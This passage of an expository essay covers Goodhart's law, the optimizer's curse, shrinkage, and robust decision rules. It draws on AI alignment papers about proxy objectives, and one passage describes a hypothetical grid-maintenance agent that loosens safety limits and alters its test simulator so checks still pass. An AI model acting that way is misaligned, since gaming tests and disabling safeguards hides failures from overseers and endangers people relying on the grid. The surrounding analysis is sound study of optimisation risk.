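The reference policy, which is the model before any optimisation, has an average true value of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The proxy looks like a good guide to this policy's answers, because its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with their true values. A maximiser always gives answer C, which has a true value of 0.4.

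The failure comes entirely from C, an answer that the reference policy gives one time in fifty. Without C, the maximiser would choose A and get 0.9. A designer who checked thirty answers sampled from the reference policy would have a better than even chance of never seeing C. The proxy scores C only 0.02 higher than A, but a maximiser picks the highest score however small the lead. Gans chose the numbers to show that such a reversal is possible, so they don't show how common it is.

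### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer who discovered answer C could correct its score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that correcting errors one at a time is hopeless when the agent is very capable and there are too many possible outcomes to list. In their model, the agent understands the world perfectly, and only its objective is wrong.

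A true reward function gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer must choose a proxy reward function without knowing what the environment will be like. Both functions depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about. The agent then learns exactly how likely each of its policies is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

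Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. *Primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They assume that primordial value is far below contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it is below a safety threshold between the two.

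Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/a) × KL(s‖b).

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the information is measured in bits, it is also a lower limit on the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy.

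The factor 1/a enters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will allow. The proxy has to work like a ranked list of safe outcomes, which the agent moves down until it finds one it can reach. If each outcome is reachable with probability a, the list needs about 1/a entries. The KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suggest that describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

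However, the bound can be much lower. With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. It becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or attainability is far below one in a million. The estimate in terabytes may also be too high, because picking out *some* safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full.

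The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Independence rules out generalisation, so an agent that learned that a blackout at noon is bad would have no reason to think the same of a blackout at 12:01.

A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but a becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell, which may be much higher. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay large, and support this with a case in which each policy determines its outcome and the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none. This assumption favours their conclusion. If a cell instead contains a thousand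 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the cell is attainable with probability about one in a thousand, and the bound is about a thousand times smaller. They acknowledge that real rewards will probably never fit such a partition exactly, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

Both theorems concern an objective the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that kept learning about the designer's preferences as it acted could start with a less complete one.

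### Why some pressure beats none

The same paper contains a more hopeful result about an agent that doesn't maximise fully. This agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

β × expected proxy reward − KL(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is the reference policy, here a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and β is the optimisation pressure. At β = 0, the agent follows the reference policy. As β grows, it concentrates on the policies within P₀ that have the highest proxy reward.

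Marklund and colleagues prove what they call *Goldilocks' law* for finite sets of policies and outcomes. No matter how few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit, combined with some optimisation pressure above zero, gives a higher expected true value than the reference policy. The only other condition is that the best uninformed policies must have some chance of differing in their actual value.

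The proof constructs a proxy by adding bell-curve noise to a small multiple of the true reward. When β first rises above zero, expected true value changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between proxy value and true value among the policies in P₀. The noise is independent of the true reward, so it contributes nothing to that covariance, which is therefore a small multiple of the variance in true value. That variance is positive, so slight optimisation pressure must increase expected true value.

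The theorem doesn't show how far a designer can raise the pressure β before true value starts to fall, and the gain at the best pressure may be tiny. It also gives no guarantee for a proxy the designer already has, since Marklund and colleagues construct their own.

Gans's example with three answers shows why the right pressure is hard to find. As β increases from zero, the average true value rises from 0.743 to about 0.86 and then falls towards 0.4. If C had a true value of 1 instead of 0.4, with the same scores and reference probabilities, full maximisation would be best. A designer who knows only the scores and reference probabilities can't tell these two cases apart.

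### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who can verify that an agent's values closely resemble human values before they release it. The agent then optimises its own values, which are a proxy for human values, with ever-increasing power. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if human value always ends up at its lowest possible level. This is much worse than the outcome Thomas and Kwa describe, in which selection achieves nothing.

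The first model has a finite number of states, which people value on a scale from 0 to 1. A test limits the share of states about which the agent and people may disagree. If people value no state at 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows disagreement about even one state. In one example, two railway switches have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the last at 1 will crash the trains. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and an error about one of them can be enough to cause a crash. If people value some states at 1, the agent must also disagree about all of those to prefer a catastrophe, so a somewhat looser test is safe.

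In a second model, which has continuous states, no test of this kind excludes every catastrophic proxy, however strict the test is. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the human value function at its worst point. The spike can be thin enough for the proxy to pass the test, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will still find it. Ma and Zhao's theorem that a near-perfect model can rank the worst candidate first has a similar basis.

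In the third model, the agent cares about everything that people care about but may weigh it differently. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that some agent of this kind will reduce human value to a given level or lower if and only if there is such a low-value state on the frontier, where one good can increase only if another decreases. The worst outcome is possible only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

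Cross and colleagues' theorems don't need Marklund and colleagues' assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, but they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Marklund and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, every proxy with too little information has an expected value below the threshold. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. A bias towards simple functions might provide these probabilities, but they would depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

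Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers. But their definition of catastrophe applies only as optimising power grows without limit, so their theorems don't establish how much pressure is safe.

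## Whether better Bayesian reasoning makes restraint unnecessary

A Bayesian can accept that maximising selects for overestimates and still see no reason for restraint. If the grower knows that the best of ten trial results is usually a lucky one, she should lower her estimate of that variety. Once she has lowered it by the right amount, she should plant whichever variety has the highest expected value, because any other rule would make her give up value she expects to get.

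Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a very general form of this objection in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Suppose an agent is unsure what is valuable, and someone advises it to judge each plan by the least favourable of the value functions it thinks possible. The adviser needs a reason to expect this rule to work well, and the agent can add any such reason to its probabilities and utilities and weigh it against everything else it knows. The worst-case rule doesn't allow this weighing, which Armstrong illustrates by imagining a trillion trillion variables, only one of which would do harm if it fell below zero. An agent that follows the rule won't let any of them fall below zero, whatever it could gain, although letting any particular one do so would almost certainly be harmless.

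### How shrinkage works

The correction that Smith and Winkler propose for the optimizer's curse replaces each estimate with the average true value of the options that would produce such an estimate. Suppose the true values of seed varieties follow a bell curve with mean m and variance T, and the errors in the trials follow another with mean zero and variance E. Then

corrected estimate = m + [T / (T + E)] × (trial result − m).

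Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every result towards the mean. If T and E are both 1, the factor is one half. On average, the best of ten trial results will then be about 2.2 above the mean, while the true value of the variety that produced it will be about 1.1 above. Halving the result's distance from the mean gives the right forecast, so the grower is no longer disappointed on average.

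She still plants the same variety, though. Halving every result leaves the order unchanged, so equal shrinkage improves her forecast without improving her harvest. It changes her choice only if the options differ in noise, or if she already knows what one of them is worth. In this example m is 0 and T is 1:

| Variety | Trial result | Error variance | Factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
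| Usual | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| New, tested carefully | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| New, tested roughly | 3 | 5 | 1/6 | 0.5 |

The correction reverses the order, so the usual variety now ranks first. The grower has chosen the familiar option purely by maximising expected value, so some of the case for familiar action does not require departing from the standard rule.

### Estimating what a charity achieves

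GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) applies this reasoning to donations. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. Karnofsky compares a new restaurant, with three reviews averaging 5 stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one seems the better choice. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The site didn't justify the number ten, but the older restaurant stays ahead with any number above about 0.7.

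Karnofsky applies the bell-curve formula to charities, where it sharply discounts extravagant claims. Suppose the value of one's actions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone claims that a donation would be worth X. If the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X, the corrected value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim deserves less weight. Someone who instead allowed a 99.99% chance that the claim of 1,000 was worthless would still value that donation at 0.1, a hundred times too much by this formula.

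This conclusion depends on the bell curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher, replied in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for such cases. If enormous true values are more common than a bell curve implies, claims of enormous value deserve more credit. Ord also thought that Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. He read the essay as a valid criticism of maximising uncorrected figures, but not of maximising correctly calculated expected value.

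Karnofsky, however, thinks that people can rarely calculate the correction. The formula needs an average to shrink towards, and it isn't clear whether a charity that treats parasitic worms should be compared with other such charities, with all health charities or with all charities. Nobody has these averages anyway. David Barry, another commenter, showed how much depends on the choice. Suppose a programme that appears to save a life for $100 is in the top 5% of its field. If the middle 95% of the field spans four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical programme spends about $4,500 per life saved. If it spans only one order of magnitude, a typical programme spends about $260.

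Karnofsky therefore prefers to adjust by intuition. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects to calling this Bayesian. It argues that anyone who can describe a prior distribution can do the formal calculation, even if the prior is poorly justified, so if Karnofsky can't do it, his intuitions may not be a prior at all. The analyst thinks Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results, but that most philanthropy has no such data.

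By 2023, GiveWell's researchers were adjusting the inputs to each calculation by judgement, according to its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Follow-ups to one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. Noah Haber, an outside critic, urged the researchers to rank programmes by a low estimate, such as the 20th percentile. They declined because they had already corrected for the noise and would be penalising it twice. They say they don't know whether the 87% cut is too large or too small, because they can't observe the true effect.

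### When the correction is wrong

Suppose the grower believes that her trials have an error variance of 1, but it is really 3. She halves her results when she should divide them by four, so her corrected estimates are twice as large as they should be. She corrects a result of 3 to 1.5, although varieties with that result are worth only 0.75 on average. If her usual variety is worth 1, she replaces it with one that is probably worse.

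She might notice the problem in her records, because her results will have a variance of 4 instead of the 2 she expected. But they would also have a variance of 4 if she were right about the errors and the true values had a variance of 3. In that case the right factor would be three quarters, and she should be shrinking her results less. To tell the two cases apart, she has to test the same varieties again, and nobody can run a similar test on a plan that can't be tried out first.

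Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues more generally that an average of several roughly right value functions is still only roughly right, so if optimising one of them is dangerous, optimising the average should be too. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree.

Bayesian guarantees usually rest on realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Without it, her beliefs may settle on the wrong answer, as they did for the grower who considered only 0.85 and 0.95, or they may never settle. Suppose half of all seasons are wet, but she considers only one quarter and three quarters as the chance of a wet season. Each wet season triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each dry one divides them by three. After a hundred seasons, ten more wet ones than dry would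 be unremarkable, but she would then give odds of about 59,000 to 1 for three quarters. A later run of dry seasons will make her almost as sure of one quarter, and she will keep swinging between the two for ever.

Demski thinks calibrated learning handles chance errors better. Value estimates, like forecasts, can be calibrated, so that options rated 0.8 are worth 0.8 on average. An agent can check this against its record without assuming that any of its hypotheses is true. If options rated above 0.99 have been worth 0.5 on average, the agent should lower its estimates for them, and it may then prefer an option rated 0.989.

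GiveWell has begun to record how its forecasts turn out. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* covers 198 forecasts whose outcomes were known by 2024. Events its researchers gave a 10–20% chance happened 25% of the time, while events they thought likely happened slightly less often than forecast. Moving these forecasts towards the middle, as shrinkage does, would have made them more accurate.

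Their estimates of a whole programme's value are harder to check. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reassesses four grants. One paid for incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria and averted about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000, mainly because it cost half as much per child as expected. Another paid for chlorine dispensers at water points, but only about a third as many people used them as expected. The other two did roughly as well as predicted. Four grants are too few to show whether the estimates are too high on average, and even the figure of 8,000 deaths relies on evidence from an older trial.

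Calibration also depends on a track record that covers the option being considered. A maximiser tends to choose options with extreme ratings, which it has rarely or never encountered. Demski accepts that calibrated learning offers little protection in those cases.

### Outvoting the truth

Even if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may choose a plan that is terrible according to that hypothesis. Suppose it considers five equally likely hypotheses about what is valuable, each of which scores plans from 0 to 1.

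| Plan | Score on the true hypothesis | Score on each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

A maximiser chooses the unfamiliar plan, which is in fact worthless. Demski points out that the true hypothesis is guaranteed to have some influence only if its weight is more than one half. If its weight is w, the plan that scores highest under it has an average score of at least w, while a plan that scores 0 under it can average up to 1 − w. The first average is guaranteed to be larger only when w is above one half.

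An agent is sometimes right to ignore a hypothesis. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers an agent that must pick one of several levers without knowing which one gives a reward, and never sees the result. It can't do better than to pick the most likely one. Demski also concedes that the worst case may be rare, because hypotheses that fit the same evidence will agree about a lot.

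Armstrong's main reply is that the sacrifice is much less likely if value falls steeply when something important is lost. If the unfamiliar plan scored −5 instead of 0 under the true hypothesis, its average would be −0.2, and a maximiser would choose the familiar plan. The agent has to know about the steep loss, but it needn't know which hypothesis is true.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong considers a larger case, in which an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising variables that start at zero. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. If it considers only the five, it spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the rest at zero. If its utility is instead the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter, neglecting any one of them would leave that utility at zero, so the agent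 spreads its budget and raises nearly all the variables to about 1. Armstrong also makes some variables forty times as expensive to raise. The agent neglects these if there are only a few, on the chance that none of them matters. Once there are about forty, that chance is below 2%, and the agent raises them as well.

The agent in this example behaves conservatively because it maximises the right utility function. But Armstrong gave it a complete list of the variables that might matter and told it that more of each was better. He accepts that finding such a list may be hard, and he acknowledges in the 2021 post that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if a key variable is missing. The agent can also reject a good plan because of a false hypothesis under which losses are steep.

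Knowing only that a proxy is imperfect is much less useful. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong shows that if an agent thinks its proxy is as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other, the errors cancel and it maximises the proxy as before. People who invoke Goodhart's law usually know more than this. If a factory that wants nails rewards straight pieces of metal, they expect that maximising the number of pieces will be worse than carrying on as usual. An agent that shares this expectation will avoid the policy that produces the most pieces. But a commenter objected that the agent could find a very different policy that also produces a huge number of pieces and hardly any nails, because it may learn nothing about that policy from knowing that the first is bad.

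### Asking before acting

An agent that can ask questions has another way to avoid a bad choice. A commenter on Demski's post argued that if a plan would be very bad under even one plausible hypothesis, it is worth checking with someone before going ahead. The grower who thinks there is a 0.75 chance that her climate is the wetter of two plants the bold crop if she has no further information, and expects 14. If she could find out which climate she is in, she would plant the bold crop in the wetter one, for 17, and the familiar crop in the drier one, for 9.5. That averages about 15.1, so finding out is worth about 1.1 to her.

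Demski replied that an agent will put only limited resources into gathering information, and that no available evidence may be able to distinguish between some hypotheses. The agent will then optimise hard for the average of the hypotheses that remain.

Another difficulty is that the agent uses its own beliefs to decide whether a question is worth asking. The grower who considers only probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 would plant the bold crop in either case, so she would see no value in learning which is right. But if the true probability is 0.7, which she hasn't considered, she is the grower who most needs to ask.

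### Doubting one's own doubts

The *AISC team report*, by a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, distinguishes an agent's ideal beliefs from the beliefs it can work out in practice. An agent with ideal beliefs forecasts the value of its chosen option correctly on average, because it has already allowed for the tendency to choose options that look good by luck. In one of the team's simulations, the spread of the error in an option's score varied between options, and the agent couldn't see it. Very high scores came mostly from very noisy options, so options with moderate scores were better on average. An agent with ideal beliefs would know this and choose an option with a moderate score.

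Real agents have to estimate their beliefs, so the corrected value they calculate only approximates the ideal one, and maximising it means optimising a new proxy. An agent could add a second layer of probabilities about errors in the first, but that layer would also be an estimate. The team suspects that such layers don't help. They argue that if a second layer improved the agent's beliefs, the agent must have done a poor job on the first.

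The grower's trials show that this is too pessimistic. Suppose she stops assuming that the error variance is 1 and gives equal chances to 1 and 3, when it is in fact 3. Bayes' rule then produces these corrections:

| Trial result | Assuming a variance of 1 | Allowing for 1 or 3 | Right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.5 |

The extra layer removes most of the error, and it helps most with extreme results, where a maximiser is most exposed. A result of 6 is about 64 times as likely if the variance is 3, so it is evidence that her trials are noisy. If her usual variety is worth 1, she now stays with it when a new one scores 3. The team could answer that she did a poor job the first time. That is true, and she corrected it by adding the extra layer.

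But more doubt doesn't always help. If the error variance is really 10, her corrected figure of 1.52 is nearly three times too high. If it is really 1, she loses 0.5 by keeping her usual variety. Some doubts, such as those about which of the two climates she is in, cancel out and change nothing.

### Judging a rule from inside or outside

A grower who is sure that her error variance is 1 expects to gain 0.5 by replacing her usual variety with one that scored 3. Someone who knows that the variance is 3 expects her to lose 0.25. Each calculation is correct for the variance it assumes. Bayesians who reject restraint judge her rule by her own beliefs, under which no rule has a higher expected gain than maximising, while Demski judges such rules by how well they work when the beliefs are wrong. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* also rejects simply acting on adjusted probabilities,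 because people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action.

A Bayesian can reply that any reason the grower has to distrust her trials is already part of her beliefs, so she should correct her estimates accordingly. But the person who follows a rule is not always the one who chooses it. Suppose a seed cooperative writes planting rules for growers who are all sure that their error variance is 1, while the cooperative thinks 3 is just as likely. It should tell them to keep a usual variety worth 1 when a new one scores 3, since it expects the new one to be worth only 0.99. The cooperative maximises expected value by making its growers hold back. If it had no idea how noisy the trials were, it couldn't do this calculation and would need another way to choose a rule.

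## Choosing against the worst nearby distribution

An agent that can't assign probabilities to the ways its model might be wrong can still estimate the worst outcome each option could have if the model were wrong, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It also has to decide how wrong the model could be, since almost any option looks terrible under some distribution.

### Maxmin expected utility

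Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with another of Ellsberg's thought experiments. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has fifty of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in urn B. Correctly guessing a ball's colour wins $100. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half in urn B.

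Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set C of distributions and value each bet by its lowest expected utility in the set:

value = min over Q in C of E<sub>Q</sub>[u],

where E<sub>Q</sub>[u] is the average utility under Q. If the set for urn B contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, and the prize has a utility of 100, a bet on urn B is worth 40 and a bet on urn A is worth 50. The rule of taking the option with the highest such value is *maxmin expected utility*. A grower whose set contains every probability of a wet season from 0.8 to 0.95 values the bold crop at 8 and the familiar crop at 9.6. Maximality allowed her to plant either crop, but maxmin requires the familiar one.

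Gilboa and Schmeidler published the theorem behind this rule in 1989. It keeps most of the standard conditions on preferences but weakens independence. The agent's ranking of two options must stay the same if a lottery might replace either of them with the same sure payoff, but it may change if the replacement is uncertain. The theorem also adds a condition called *uncertainty aversion*, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two options never ranks a coin toss between them lower. With urn B, tossing a coin to choose a colour protects the agent against the unknown mixture, because it gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Preferences satisfy all the conditions if and only if they follow the maxmin rule for some set of distributions.

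The theorem doesn't specify which set to use, as Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) point out in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, add that the rule alone doesn't determine how the set should change as evidence comes in. This matters in practice because investors and insurers now widely use distributionally robust optimisation, which is based on maxmin. As with maximality, the grower's choice depends on the lowest probability in her set, however implausible she finds it.

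### Putting a price on the shift

Hansen and Sargent use a softer rule. They imagine an adversary who looks at the option the agent is considering and replaces her belief P with another distribution Q to make the option look bad. The adversary must pay for the change, at a price of θ for each nat of KL divergence between Q and P. The value of the option is what the agent expects under Q plus the adversary's payment:

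value = min over Q of { E<sub>Q</sub>[u] + θ KL(Q‖P) }.

These are multiplier preferences, under which distant distributions matter more when θ is low.

The minimum has a simple formula, which takes four steps to derive when there are finitely many states x:

1. At the minimum, the adversary can't gain by moving a little probability from one state to another. The quantity u(x) + θ ln[Q(x)/P(x)] must therefore be the same for every state.
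2. It follows that Q(x) = P(x) exp(−u(x)/θ) / Z. Here Z is the sum of P(x) exp(−u(x)/θ) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is also the average of exp(−u/θ) under P.
3. Taking logarithms gives ln[Q(x)/P(x)] = −u(x)/θ − ln Z. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by θ gives the adversary's payment, θ KL(Q‖P) = −E<sub>Q</sub>[u] − θ ln Z.
4. Adding the payment to E<sub>Q</sub>[u] cancels the two averages and leaves

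value = −θ ln E<sub>P</sub>[exp(−u/θ)].

The adversary's distribution Q has dropped out. The agent doesn't have to search through possible shifts, because she can calculate the result from her own belief P. For large θ, the formula is close to

E<sub>P</sub>[u] − Var<sub>P</sub>[u] / (2θ),

where Var<sub>P</sub>[u] is the variance of the option's utility under P. The two are equal if utility follows a bell curve. Guarding against a distribution shift therefore amounts to maximising expected value minus a penalty, as in regularisation. The penalty here falls on options whose payoffs vary a lot between states, because those are the options that a shift can hurt.

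### The two crops

The table shows how the grower values the crops at different prices, starting from her belief that a wet season has probability 0.9.

| θ | Wet probability the adversary chooses against the bold crop | Value of bold crop | Value of familiar crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.90 | 14 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| 52 | 0.74 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 0.31 | −1.4 | 9.8 |

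At θ = 20, the adversary lowers the probability of a wet season to 0.31, which gives the bold crop an expected value of −21.43. This change is 1.004 nats, so the adversary's penalty is 20 × 1.004 = 20.08, and adding it brings the bold crop's value to −1.35. The familiar crop pays nearly the same in either season, so the adversary can do little to reduce its value and lowers the probability only to 0.89. The two crops have equal value when θ is about 52, and below that the grower plants the familiar one.

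The variance formula works well at θ = 200, where it gives the bold crop a value of 13.2. At θ = 20 it gives 5.9, which is far too high, because variance doesn't reflect that the bold crop's rare outcome is a disaster. A grower who relied on the formula would keep planting the bold crop until θ fell to about 39.

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) observe in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* that a rule of this kind also limits how badly an option can do under any distribution, because the adversary could have chosen that distribution and didn't. If the truth is Q, the option's expected value is at least its calculated value minus θ KL(Q‖P). For the familiar crop at θ = 20, if the true wet probability is 0.7, the expected value can be at most 0.154 × 20, or about 3.1, below the calculated value. This guarantees the grower an average of at least 6.7, and her actual average would be 9.4.

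The penalty still doesn't protect against errors that the belief distribution rules out. If the grower is certain that ten doses of fertiliser will add 90 to her yield, the adversary has no variation to exploit, so the penalty is zero. The rule therefore favours familiar options only to the extent that she is more uncertain about unfamiliar ones.

A heavy tail of bad outcomes causes the opposite problem. If the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse, E<sub>P</sub>[exp(−u/θ)] is infinite for every θ. The option's value is then minus infinity, so the agent will refuse it however good it is on average.

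### A limit or a price

Restricting the adversary to a set of distributions can lead to the same decision as penalising it for KL divergence. Hansen and colleagues show that for every hard limit on how far the adversary may go in KL divergence, some value of the penalty θ leads to the same decision. For every penalty, some limit also leads to the same decision, if it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first. They usually work with the penalty because it is easier to compute.

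The two rules still value options differently, and Andrews and colleagues set out which conditions lead to which rule. Under a hard limit on the shift, a chance that a sure payoff will replace the outcome never changes how the agent ranks two options. Under a penalty on the shift, it can. Suppose the grower's landlord will roll a ten-sided die and pay her a fixed sum instead of her harvest unless it lands on one particular side. With θ = 20, she now prefers the bold crop, because the stakes are a tenth of what they were, which has the same effect as raising θ to 200. An agent that penalises shifts per nat is thus more cautious about large gambles than small ones, while a maxmin agent with a fixed set of distributions is equally cautious about both.

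The softer rule, which penalises more distant distributions, has its own characteristic condition, which Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. If two options give the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect which of them the agent prefers. This rules out the common preferences about Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow, and adding yellow to both bets makes them both win in that case. An agent that follows the principle must therefore prefer red in both cases or black in both. Maxmin allows the common preferences and the softer rule doesn't, so the softer rule can't explain part of the behaviour that the theory of ambiguity was developed to explain.

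Andrews and colleagues combine the two rules, so that an agent can rule out some errors completely and penalise the rest. Their example is an experiment run by two teams, where a researcher trusts the first team's data but suspects that the second departed from the protocol. They also prove a result that limits the case for restraint. If a researcher measures losses by squared error and penalises every departure from her model without ruling any out, then in large samples her best estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, the same one she would use if she trusted the model completely. Her fear of error only lowers the value she puts on that estimate.

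The grower can sometimes do better by dividing her land. If payoffs are proportional to area and θ = 20, her best plan is to plant the bold crop on about 18% of the land, which is worth 10.1, more than either crop alone. A maxmin grower with a set of wet-season probabilities would plant only one crop, unless the two tied.

For the divided field, the adversary's best reply is a wet-season probability of about 0.83, where both crops have the same expected value, so a Bayesian with that belief could choose the same division. Hansen and colleagues show more generally that, when the order of moves doesn't matter, a cautious decision is also optimal under some pessimistic belief. But that belief depends on the payoffs. If both crops did badly in wet seasons, the adversary would raise the probability of a wet season instead of lowering it. Bayesians object to this because the grower's potential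 losses aren't evidence about the weather.

### Distrust or dislike of risk

Ranking options by −θ ln E<sub>P</sub>[exp(−u/θ)] gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −exp(−u/θ) under P. Hansen and Sargent point out that the robust agent therefore makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser who trusts P completely but has −exp(−u/θ) as her utility function. Control engineers use the same function to make automatic controllers more cautious.

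A Bayesian could conclude that the adversary is unnecessary and that the grower just dislikes risk more than her payoffs suggested. Her choices between crops can't distinguish these explanations, but we can test them by asking how much she values a roulette wheel that offers the bold crop's payoffs, with a known probability of 0.9 for the good one. If she only dislikes risk, she will value the wheel and the crop equally. If she distrusts her weather forecast, she will value the wheel at 14 and the crop at −1.4 when θ is 20. People show the same preference for known odds when they bet on urn A.

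### Robust regression and the lasso

Statisticians have found similar links between guarding against error and adding a penalty. The *lasso* fits a linear model to several inputs while penalising the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which often sets some of them to zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove that it is also the solution to a worst-case problem.

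Suppose a researcher predicts yields y from columns of data X, such as rainfall and temperature, using coefficients w. She fears that each column contains errors, and that the errors in column i have a total size of at most c<sub>i</sub>. Write ‖·‖ for the square root of a sum of squares, and Δ for the table of errors. Then

max over allowed Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + Σ c<sub>i</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>|.

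An error of size c<sub>i</sub> in column i can change the predictions by at most c<sub>i</sub>|w<sub>i</sub>|. The worst case occurs when the errors in every column push the predictions further in the direction they already miss. So a researcher who prepares for the worst errors minimises the ordinary misfit plus a penalty on the coefficients.

This explains why the lasso drops some inputs entirely. If rainfall is the only input, the best slope is exactly zero once c is large enough that the errors could have produced the whole apparent relation between rainfall and yield.

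The equivalence holds only if the errors in each column have their own limit, independent of the errors in the others, and the misfit is the square root of the sum of squares. The standard lasso uses the sum itself, which produces the same range of solutions but at different penalty strengths. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the equivalence with the standard lasso for orthonormal inputs, whose columns are at right angles to one another and have length one.

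Other assumptions about the errors lead to other penalties. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes earlier work by Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret, who limited the total error across all columns. This limit produces a penalty on the square root of the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them zero. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that combining the two kinds of error gives the *elastic net*, a method with two penalties, each of which controls the protection against one kind of error.

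Different sets of errors produce different penalties, so someone who wants a particular penalty can often find a set that justifies it. The 2014 paper raises this worry about the lasso, whose penalty might be an artefact of the errors the researcher chose to consider. The equivalence identifies the errors that a penalty guards against, so a researcher can check whether her data are likely to contain them, but it doesn't prove that the penalty will improve predictions.

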